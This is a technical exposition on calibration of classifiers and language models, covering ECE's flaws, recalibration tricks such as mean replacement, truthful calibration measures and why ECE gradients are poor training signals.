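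Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 had its lowest ECE at epoch 60 and its highest accuracy at epoch 200, the end of training, when its ECE was about 3.4% and its accuracy 94.6%. The same network finished with an ECE of 9.2% on CIFAR-100. A vision transformer and a fine-tuned language model, Llama3-8B, also reached their lowest ECE early and gained only a little accuracy afterwards.

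Xie and colleagues then grouped the CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence in them at epoch 60. With further training, its confidence on the uncertain images rose almost to the level of the others. The network's outputs may still contain the information that distinguished these images. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 are hard to tell apart on a graph, but a temperature of 4 turns them into 0.85 and 0.91.

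Calibration can get worse without a rise in the test NLL. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on four image datasets for up to 300 epochs. Under the ordinary NLL, the ECE worsened over the epochs in all but two cases, one on photographs of food and one on CIFAR-100, where it improved only marginally. Yet the NLL on held-out validation data kept falling, so anyone watching only the NLL would have missed the problem. Presumably, the networks' improvement at separating the classes lowered the NLL by more than their worsening calibration raised it.

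In other cases the NLL does rise. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) split it into calibration and refinement terms and estimated both during training. As the network overfitted, its accuracy stayed constant, the refinement term stayed fairly flat, and the whole increase in the validation NLL came from the calibration term. Recalibration can repair this kind of damage, although a rising validation NLL is usually taken as a sign that a network is getting worse at its task.

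### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Early stopping keeps the version of a model from the epoch with the best validation score, which is often the NLL. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that using the NLL picks the wrong epoch, because its calibration term and refinement term reach their minima at different times.

| Epoch | Calibration term | Refinement term | Validation NLL |
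|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The NLL is lowest at epoch 100, although neither the calibration term nor the refinement term is at its minimum there. Perfect recalibration would leave only the refinement term, lowering the NLL to 0.27 for the model from epoch 100 and to 0.24 for the model from epoch 200. Epoch 200 therefore gives the best model after recalibration, even though it has the worst NLL beforehand.

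Finding the refinement term exactly would mean searching over every possible recalibration, which would badly overfit a finite validation set. Berta and colleagues therefore search only over temperatures. After each epoch they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the NLL after scaling. When training ends, they keep the model from the epoch where this NLL was lowest, together with its temperature.

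They fit the temperature and measure the NLL on the same validation data. This worked as well as cross-validation, perhaps because there is only one number to fit. The temperature would go to zero if the model got every validation case right, so as a precaution they mix the uniform distribution into the scaled probabilities with weight $1/(N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of validation cases.

They trained two kinds of network ten times on each of three image datasets, setting aside a tenth of the training data for validation. One of the datasets, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the average test NLL for three ways of choosing the epoch. All the values were calculated after temperature scaling, so the three methods differ only in the epoch they choose.

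| Network and dataset | Lowest NLL | Highest accuracy | Lowest NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The gain is about 3% on CIFAR-100 and close to zero on SVHN. The extra epochs made the network better at distinguishing more certain cases from less certain ones, which accuracy does not measure. They did not produce more correct answers on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 73.0% with the new rule and 73.2% with the old one.

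On tables of mixed data, such as customer records, the rule helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows. Results for smaller datasets were noisy. At 10,000 rows, the validation set had 1,600 cases, and Berta and colleagues warn that their rule can overfit small validation sets more easily than plain NLL.

They also show that the two minima separate in a very simple model. Inputs from each of two classes follow a bell-shaped distribution, with the same spread for both classes and centres on opposite sides of zero. A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ outputs $1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$. The direction of $w$ determines how well the classifier separates the classes, which they summarise in a number $a$ called its expertise. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The length of $w$ relative to the spread of the data determines how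 confident the classifier is, and the classifier is calibrated exactly when this relative length equals $a$. A classifier with an expertise of 2 has an error rate of 15.9%. If the relative length of its weight vector is 4, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 calibrates it exactly.

Training does not force the length to match the expertise. For logistic regression with many features, Berta and colleagues calculated both terms at different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Weakening the penalty corresponds to training for longer. If most features are about equally informative, the calibration term usually reaches its minimum first, as it does in image networks. If a few informative features are mixed with many poor ones, the refinement term reaches its minimum first, and training past that point would improve calibration but not refinement. Choosing the penalty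 by the refinement term lowered the final NLL by 2% in their main example and by up to 25% where the minima were far apart.

### When a low loss does imply calibration

Overfitting is not the only cause, because a model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature $x$. Half the cases are in class 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are in class 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

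Logistic regression has to fit a smooth curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest expected NLL is close to $1/(1 + e^{-1.45x})$, which rises from 0.19 to 0.81 across the overlap. When this model gives a probability of 0.75, class 1 occurs half the time, and when it gives 0.85, class 1 always occurs. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has a higher NLL.

A simple correction of the outputs would lower the NLL of this model, but logistic regression cannot apply one, because its logit must be a straight-line function of $x$. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such missed corrections are the only way for miscalibration to arise. Let $f$ be the predicted probability of class 1, and $y$ the outcome, 0 or 1. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error,

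$$\text{smCE} = \max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f)\,\eta(f)\big]$$

where $\eta$ gives every prediction a weight between −1 and 1. The weights must vary slowly: two predictions that differ by 0.1 can have weights that differ by at most 0.1. If the model overstates probabilities near 0.9, negative weights there make the expression positive. For the forecaster who says 0.99 on low-pressure days and 0.01 on other days, when the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, the smooth calibration error is 0.044.

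Now let $G$ be the largest reduction in the expected squared error, $(y - f)^2$, that one can achieve by changing each prediction from $f$ to $f + \eta(f)$, with $\eta$ varying just as slowly. The theorem is

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le G \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

The proof is short. Expanding the square shows that the adjustment reduces the expected error by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f)\,\eta(f)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(f)^2\big]$$

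The upper bound holds because the first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error and the second can only subtract from it. For the lower bound, let $s$ be the smooth calibration error and $\eta$ the weights that attain it. Adjusting the predictions by $s\,\eta$ reduces the squared error by at least $2s^2 - s^2 = s^2$. If an adjusted prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end lowers the error further. For the forecaster above, the best adjustment restores 0.9 and 0.1 and reduces the squared error by 0.0081, which lies between $0.044^2 = 0.0019$ and $2 \times 0.044 = 0.088$.

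A similar theorem holds for the NLL if the adjustments change each logit by at most 4. If no slowly varying adjustment of this kind lowers the expected NLL by more than $g$, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{g/2}$. For example, the error is at most 0.1 if no such adjustment lowers the expected NLL by more than 0.02. For the theorem to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, that limit must be 0.0002 or less.

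A model can be calibrated without being close to the best possible one. The constant forecaster in the town with the barometer has a poor NLL, but it is calibrated because no function of its single output can improve that NLL. Calibration depends on whether a model could still lower its loss by adjusting its outputs. A decision tree can make such an adjustment by changing the probability at each leaf, and a neural network can approximate one with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained network to have already made any worthwhile adjustment. They offer this as a plausible assumption about training, not as part of the theorem.

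### Finite training data

The theorem concerns the loss over the whole population. If we apply it to the training set alone, it guarantees calibration only there. Once a network has memorised its training images, adjusting its outputs can barely lower the training loss, but it may greatly lower the loss on new images. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 is a slowly varying adjustment, so if this temperature scaling substantially lowers the test NLL, the network was not at the kind of optimum the theorem requires.

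Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, supply the missing step for some simpler models. They study two-class problems in which training minimises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of the learned function. This L2 penalty is closely related to weight decay. If the family of models contains all its own slowly varying adjustments, the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most

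$$\sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}}$$

where err is how far the optimiser stopped short of the lowest penalised loss. On new data the bound has two further terms, one for the flexibility of the family and one for sampling error, and both shrink as the training set grows. A small $\lambda$ improves calibration on the training set but allows more complicated functions, which makes that calibration less likely to carry over. In experiments on artificial data the smooth calibration error was accordingly lowest at intermediate values of $\lambda$. With a very large $\lambda$, logistic models fell back on the overall class frequency for every input, which again made them almost perfectly calibrated and useless.

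The assumption about the family fails for most of the models that Fujisawa and Futami examine. They analyse kernel methods, which predict from the similarity of a new input to the training examples. With one standard measure of similarity, the assumption holds when the input is a single number, as it is in recalibration, but not when there are several features. They prove a weaker bound for those cases, which for the squared error is

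$$\text{smCE} \le \sqrt{\lambda + \frac{20}{\sqrt{\lambda n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}}$$

for $n$ training examples and similarities of at most 1. It holds with probability $1 - \delta$. Even with the best choice of $\lambda$, guaranteeing a smooth calibration error of 0.1 takes about 2.7 billion examples. The result explains why regularisation and more data help, but it is far too loose to certify a particular model, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

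### Base language models

A base language model, which has had only pretraining, is trained with the same NLL loss that made image classifiers overconfident. The image networks of 2017 were trained on the same 50,000 pictures hundreds of times, whereas pretraining often goes through its text only once. Each passage is then new to the model when it affects the weights, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why recent large models are well calibrated, since an adjustment that would lower the loss on new text would also have lowered the training loss.

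Direct measurements of next-token calibration mostly date from 2020 to 2024 and include OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, take this calibration as established and ask whether it extends to whole answers. A model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", so no single token probability gives its confidence in that answer. They therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence.

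Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to this setting. Suppose that when a model has 70% confidence in its most common answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its NLL by making every wording of that answer slightly less probable. But because it writes one token at a time, it can make this correction only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to end up with that answer. They predict that base models will be calibrated on questions where they can make this estimate. The link between calibration and the absence of useful corrections has been proved, but the claim that pretraining finds all the corrections that are easy to learn is a conjecture with partial support.

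The prediction fit the results of more than 650 evaluations, which tested four families of models, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, on trivia, factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. When they reasoned step by step on the mathematics problems, they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled responses disagreed with it. The theory does not predict good calibration in this case, because a model cannot easily predict its own answer before working through the problem.

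In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. Even so, a model can be calibrated over its pretraining text as a whole while being overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another.

Calibration on text that people wrote also differs from calibration on text that the model generates. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether the entropy of a model's own text matches its NLL on human text. Known ways to correct a mismatch raise the NLL. The paper describes a correction that would not raise it, but this correction requires a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary, trained to forecast the entropy of the text that would follow that token. Ordinary training probably would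 not find such a complicated correction.

Further training can undo a base model's calibration. Reinforcement learning often does so, but it optimises a different objective. Xie and colleagues provide a better test of the explanation, because they kept the NLL as the loss when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and changed the data to ARC-Challenge, a small set of science questions. The model's ECE reached a minimum early and then rose, as in the image classifiers. Fine-tuning on the NLL does not always harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, without reinforcement learning, remained fairly well calibrated.

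## Why the lowest ECE does not mark the best model

A low ECE shows only that a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A model can achieve this by discarding information, so the one with the lowest ECE may even be useless. ECE alone is therefore not enough to choose between models, even though training on the NLL can leave a network overconfident.

### Predicting the base rate

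A model that predicts the base rates (the overall proportion of each class) for every case is fully calibrated. On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are equally common, such a model would give each class a probability of 0.001 for every photograph.

The base-rate model has a true calibration error of zero, the same as a forecaster who knows the true probabilities for each photograph, so the true calibration error is not a strictly proper score. The base-rate model's NLL is $\ln 1000$, or 6.91. This is the highest expected NLL a calibrated model can have, because a constant output gives no information about the label. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove the same result for a broad family of proper scores.

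The problem also affects estimates of whether a language model's answer is correct. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and an estimator gives a probability of 0.8 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every wrong one. This estimator separates right from wrong answers perfectly but has an ECE of 0.2, while one that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The first has the better NLL, at 0.22 compared with 0.69. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) compares four such estimators. Under both ECE and a smoothed version of it, two estimators based on the base rate scored far better than one that the paper calls a probabilistic oracle.

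### Keeping the predictions and replacing the confidences

The base-rate model is right only 0.1% of the time on ImageNet, so checking accuracy is enough to reject it. But Chidambaram and Ge describe a trick, mean replacement recalibration, that leaves accuracy unchanged. It keeps the network's predicted classes but sets the confidence of every prediction to the network's accuracy on held-out data. The remaining probability is split equally among the other classes. The confidence then matches the share of predictions that are correct.

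The experiment used a widely downloaded vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to fit each recalibration method and 40,000 to test it. Histogram binning, one of the methods in the table, replaces each output with the frequency observed in its bin.

| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
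| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03% | 5.06% | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82% | 4.53% | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Anyone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would choose mean replacement. Its ECE of 0.18% is the difference between its accuracy on the held-out photographs and on the test photographs. Better estimates of the calibration error don't help, because a version of ECE with equally filled bins and a smoothed version also gave 0.18%.

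The trick doesn't change the predicted classes and puts every prediction in a single bin, where the confidence matches the accuracy. Neither accuracy nor ECE measures whether confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Someone would need that difference to pick out the doubtful photographs and check them by hand.

The NLL more than doubles because it uses the probability of each true label. Its value of 1.45 is the highest that a calibrated model with this accuracy and 1,000 classes can have, and it has two parts:

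$$\underbrace{h(0.8514)}_{0.42} + \underbrace{(1 - 0.8514)\ln 999}_{1.03}$$

where $h$ is the two-class entropy from earlier. The 0.42 is the cost of not knowing which predictions are right. The 1.03 is the cost of treating all 999 other classes as equally likely whenever the prediction is wrong. A more careful version of the trick could keep the network's own ratios between the other classes, which would avoid much of the second cost and make the rise in NLL smaller. The first cost would remain.

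Mean replacement sometimes lowers the NLL. On the ten photographs of cats and dogs, giving every prediction a confidence of 0.70 lowers the NLL from 0.68 to 0.61, because the original confidences barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones and one mistake had a confidence of 0.95.

Another way to detect the trick is to calculate the AUC of the confidences, which measures how well they separate correct predictions from wrong ones. It is 0.5 if every confidence is the same. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, reports it alongside ECE and the Brier score for this reason. Ashukha and colleagues warn against using the AUC to compare different networks, because each network makes its own mistakes and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. That objection does not apply to two recalibrations of one network that predict the same classes.

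A useless model can also get a good proper score if the score is applied only to its confidence. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes always names a wrong class, with a confidence of 0.002. The squared error between its confidence and its correctness is only 0.000004, and its ECE is 0.002. Its Brier score over all the classes, however, is about 1. Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version of this example and point out that work on language models' confidence has used the confidence-only score.

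Chidambaram and Ge also list several widely cited papers, including studies of training methods, ensembles and early language models, that report only accuracy, ECE and closely related measures. They do not dispute the papers' findings, many of which other researchers have confirmed, but readers could not have used those measures alone to rule out a method that works like mean replacement.

### Does an infinite temperature minimise ECE?

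Ashukha and colleagues argue that one cannot optimise "ECE-like scores" directly, because constant uniform predictions minimise them. If so, the best temperature would be infinite. Whether the argument holds depends on the score.

Suppose a model classifies inputs into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, and its errors are spread evenly. It always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. The table shows the effect of raising the temperature, with ECE computed using 15 equal-width bins.

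| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | Top-label ECE | Class-wise ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1.55 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 90% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 90% | 0.77 | 0.15 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| infinite | 0.10 | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.30 |

For the top-label ECE, which is the version Ashukha and colleagues define, the claim fails at every finite temperature. Accuracy stays at 90% while the confidence falls towards $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The ECE therefore tends to

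$$\text{accuracy} - \frac{1}{C}$$

which is 0.8 here and would be 0.85 for the vision transformer. Raising the temperature far beyond its calibrated value makes the top-label ECE about as bad as it can get for this model.

The last row is different because all ten classes are tied at exactly infinite temperature. If the software breaks ties by always choosing the first class, accuracy drops to 10%, which matches the confidence, and the ECE jumps from about 0.8 to zero. A search that gradually raised the temperature would reverse direction because the ECE would get worse. This is consistent with Nixon and colleagues' results, since they tuned temperatures on the ECE without trouble.

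The claim does hold for the class-wise ECE when the classes are balanced. At very high temperatures, every class gets a probability of about 0.1 in every case and occurs in 10% of cases, so the class-wise ECE is close to zero. The calibrated temperature does equally well in this artificial example, but a real network rarely reaches zero at any moderate temperature, so an infinite temperature would give the lowest class-wise ECE. This need not be true when the classes are unbalanced. If one of two classes makes up 90% of the cases, uniform predictions leave a gap of 0.4 between each class's predicted probability and its frequency.

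The class-wise ECE falls to zero only because of the bins. It is 0.15 at a temperature of 20 and drops to zero just below 21, when all the probabilities for a class land in the same bin, although they still differ. At a temperature of 100, a class occurs in 90% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 0.106, and the true class-wise calibration error is 0.16.

### Why an honest forecaster can have a higher ECE

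An uninformative forecaster can match, but not beat, the true calibration error of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. On a finite sample, however, the uninformative forecaster can have a lower measured error. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if forecasters minimise its expected value by reporting the probabilities they believe, and found that the existing calibration measures it examined were far from truthful.

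*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities of an event are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose there are 1,000 cases. An honest forecaster reports a different number for each, so if we group only identical forecasts, every group has one member. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, and the average gap between forecast and frequency is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a single group of 1,000 and an expected gap of only 0.013.

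Pooling similar forecasts reduces the difference but does not remove it. With 15 equal-width bins, the honest forecasts fill five bins of about 200 cases each and have an expected ECE of about 0.028, while the constant forecast of 0.5 has 0.013. Even a constant forecast of 0.51, which is slightly miscalibrated, has a lower expected ECE than the honest forecasts, at about 0.015.

Hartline and colleagues also prove that, for any outcomes and not just on average, replacing all the forecasts with their mean never raises the ECE, binned or not, or the smooth calibration error. This holds for the binned ECE because the constant forecaster's error is the absolute value of the overall gap, in which overstatements and understatements cancel. The original forecaster's error is the sum of the absolute gaps in the separate bins, which cannot be smaller.

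The same result applies to confidences if the event is "this prediction is correct". Replacing each prediction's confidence with the average therefore never raises the top-label ECE, and it requires no held-out data. On the ten photographs, the average confidence is 0.76, and using it for every prediction lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0.06.

On large test sets, the advantage is small in absolute terms. With 15 equally filled bins and 40,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model with 85% accuracy would have an expected ECE of up to about half a percentage point, which is still higher than the 0.18% from mean replacement. Even if no model was trained to lower its ECE, a researcher who picks the one with the lowest ECE from many favours models that benefit from this effect.

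Forecasters who see each outcome before making their next forecast have more ways to lower their ECE by misreporting what they believe. An example from Haghtalab and colleagues uses repeated blocks of three days. A fair coin determines whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives rain probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 blocks, the coin will probably not have come up heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster's expected ECE is 0.013 rather than zero.

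A dishonest forecaster can reduce the ECE to exactly zero. If it rained on the first day of a block, they forecast 0.5 again on the second day, although they know it will be dry. If the first day was dry, they forecast 0.5 again on the third day, although they know it will rain. Each block then contains one wet day and one dry day with a forecast of 0.5. The dishonesty does show up in the NLL, which is 0.46 for this forecaster and 0.23 for the honest one.

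The incentive to misreport also exists outside contrived weather examples. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, there is always a strategy with a much lower smooth calibration error than honest forecasting over a long enough sequence. They also propose a measure that averages the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the days. A forecaster can't know which past errors will count, so trying to offset them with later forecasts gains little. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

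### A measure that removes the incentive

Proper scores such as the NLL are truthful, but an honest forecaster of fair coin flips has an average NLL of $\ln 2$ however many flips there are. Haghtalab and colleagues want a calibration measure to approach zero for this forecaster as the number of flips grows.

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that does this and is exactly truthful when the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes, as a classifier does on a test set. It divides the $n$ forecasts $r_i$ into two bins at a random boundary $q$ between 0 and 1. In each bin it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome $y_i$ and squares the sum. The averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) is the average over all boundaries:

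$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{r_i < q}(r_i - y_i)\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{r_i \ge q}(r_i - y_i)\Big)^2\right]$$

Unlike the usual squared version of ECE, this formula does not divide by the number of cases in each bin. If the forecasts are honest and the events are independent, the expected squared sum in a bin is the sum of the variances $p_i(1 - p_i)$ of its cases, where $p_i$ are the true probabilities. Adding the bins together gives the same total however the cases are grouped, so forecasters gain nothing by pooling them. For any forecasts $r$, the expected ATB is

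$$\text{ATB}(r, p) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1 - p_i)$$

where the first term is the ATB with the outcomes replaced by their true probabilities. It is zero for an honest forecaster, and the second term does not depend on the forecasts.

For two cases with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the expected smooth calibration error is 0.234 for the honest forecaster and 0.188 for one who says 0.5 both times. The expected ATB is 0.094 for both. If the cases are a random sample from a population, the honest forecaster does strictly better on ATB, but only slightly. The expected ATB of a calibrated forecaster is the average of $(r - y)^2$ divided by $n$, so the gap in expected ATB between an informative forecaster and a base-rate one shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

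The ATB removes the incentive to misreport, but it is still not a good way to rank imperfect models. The table shows the ATB of the four forecasters in the town with the barometer over 1,000 days.

| Forecasts | NLL | Expected ATB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.00025 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.00009 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.00406 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.551 | 0.00917 |

The best forecaster now ranks first, but the one who ignores the barometer ranks second, far ahead of the two who use it but misstate their confidence. Any measure that approaches zero for every calibrated forecaster and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones must produce this kind of ranking on a large enough sample.

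*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a truthful two-class measure is no longer truthful when it is applied to the confidence of predictions over more than two classes. Suppose that, in every case, three of ten classes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An honest forecaster predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.5 and has an expected error of $0.25/n$. A forecaster who reports 0.1 for all ten classes, and whose tie-breaking rule selects the third, has an expected error of $0.09/n$. This is the infinite-temperature case again, and the second forecaster gains because an outcome with a probability of 0.1 varies less than one with a probability of 0.5. Adding the error rate divided by $n$ corrects the incentive, because the honest forecaster's total becomes $0.75/n$ and the other's becomes $0.99/n$.

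Lu and colleagues then tested how well different measures rank real networks. They saved versions of a small image network throughout its training on CIFAR-100 and applied temperature scaling to each. With 2,000 bins, the rank correlation between the usual ECE and the error rate was 0.97. With five bins it was −0.28, so less accurate versions tended to have lower ECE. The correlations with 2,000 and five bins were 0.99 and 0.88 for a truthful class-wise measure, but 0.998 and 0.27 for the corrected confidence measure.

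For a calibrated model, the class-wise measure is in expectation a multiple of the Brier score, so it tracks accuracy for the same reasons that proper scores do. The guarantee that a more informative model ranks higher also requires the models to be nearly calibrated. Lu and colleagues warn that this guarantee may fail for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

Exact truthfulness is also impossible when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* for every measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts on long sequences. For example, a forecaster might face ten days with a 50% chance of rain, then ten days when rain is certain. If the first ten days all turn out dry, an honest forecaster has said 0.5 ten times without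 any rain and looks badly miscalibrated. Saying 0.5 again on the ten wet days, instead of the honest 1, would make them look perfectly calibrated, at least under a measure that ignores the order of the days.

This happens only once in 1,024 sequences, so the expected gain from planning to lie in that case is small and shrinks exponentially as the sequences get longer. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which honesty is almost optimal. These measures combine a calibration error, reduced by an allowance for sampling noise, with a small amount of squared error, which is a strictly proper score.

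## What goes wrong when ECE is given to a gradient method

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This helps only if that direction leads to better predictions, and with ECE it often doesn't, even far from the uninformative minima described in the previous section.

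### The gradient of binned ECE

Let $c_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bin sizes cancel out of the ECE formula, which leaves

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big|\sum_{i \in B_m} (c_i - a_i)\Big|$$

A very small change in the network moves the confidences slightly but normally leaves every prediction in its bin and every predicted class as it was. Only the $c_i$ then vary, and the derivative is

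$$\frac{\partial\, \text{ECE}}{\partial c_i} = \begin{cases} +1/n & \text{if the bin is overconfident} \\ -1/n & \text{if the bin is underconfident} \end{cases}$$

ECE has the same derivative with respect to every confidence in a bin, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Gradient descent on the confidences would therefore raise or lower all the confidences in the bin by the same amount, and could not separate the right predictions from the wrong ones.

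The NLL has a different derivative for each prediction. At the logit of class $k$ it is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{NLL}}{\partial z_{ik}} = \frac{p_{ik} - y_{ik}}{n}$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Descent raises the logit of the true class and lowers the rest, most strongly where the prediction was worst. To get the ECE's derivative at the same logit, one multiplies $\pm 1/n$ by the slope of the softmax, which gives

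$$\frac{\partial\, \text{ECE}}{\partial z_{ik}} = \pm\frac{c_i\,(\mathbf{1}[k = \hat{y}_i] - p_{ik})}{n}$$

The example's true label affects the gradient only by helping to determine whether the bin as a whole is overconfident.

The ten photographs of cats and dogs show the difference. For five of them, the table gives the derivatives, multiplied by $n = 10$, with respect to the gap between the two logits. A positive number means gradient descent lowers the confidence.

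| Confidence | Correct? | ECE derivative | NLL derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no | −0.21 | +0.70 |
| 0.70 | yes | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 0.90 | yes | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | no | +0.05 | +0.95 |
| 0.95 | yes | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The two predictions at 0.70 are in an underconfident bin, so descent on the ECE raises the confidence of both, including the wrong one. It lowers the correct prediction at 0.90 nearly twice as strongly as the wrong one at 0.95, because the softmax is flatter closer to 1. Descent on the NLL moves confidence in the right direction for all five predictions, up for the correct ones and down for the wrong ones.

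The NLL gradient also contains the information in the ECE. The NLL derivatives of the four predictions in the top bin add up to 0.70, or 0.07 after dividing by $n$, which is the top bin's contribution to the ECE. With two classes this holds for every bin, because the NLL derivative of a prediction is $(c_i - a_i)/n$.

The ECE's derivative with respect to a confidence also does not shrink as the bin approaches calibration. It is $1/n$ whether the bin's gap is 0.5 or 0.001, so a step of fixed size tends to overshoot and then come back.

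### Is ECE "not differentiable"?

The usual explanation for not training on ECE is that it has no derivative. *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) attributes this to two operations that are not differentiable, sorting predictions into bins and counting the correct ones. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues) specifies that the derivative of bin membership is zero inside a bin and undefined at its edges.

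The ECE as a whole has a derivative almost everywhere. The exceptions are confidences exactly on a bin edge, ties for the most probable class, and bins whose gap is exactly zero. Such isolated exceptions don't normally prevent training. The ReLU, the most common activation function in neural networks, has no derivative at zero either.

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) used ECE directly as a loss in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*. They trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and fitted a linear map on the logits to calibrate the predictions. They found that modern software passes gradients through the sorting operations, but that using the loss naively destabilised training, especially for an ensemble of networks, until they added further regularisation. The overshooting described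 above may have contributed to the instability. With the regularisation, the calibration curves were close to the diagonal.

The main problem is that the computed gradient doesn't account for predictions moving into another bin or changing class. Suppose we could adjust the ten confidences directly and moved each one at the same speed in the direction given by the gradient. After each has moved 0.02, the ECE has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08. The photograph that the classifier got wrong at a confidence of 0.52 is now at 0.50, and the next tiny step changes the classifier's answer to the correct one. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the ECE jumps to 0.17 because the lowest bin now contains two correct predictions with a mean confidence of only 0.53. The NLL of this photograph changes smoothly throughout.

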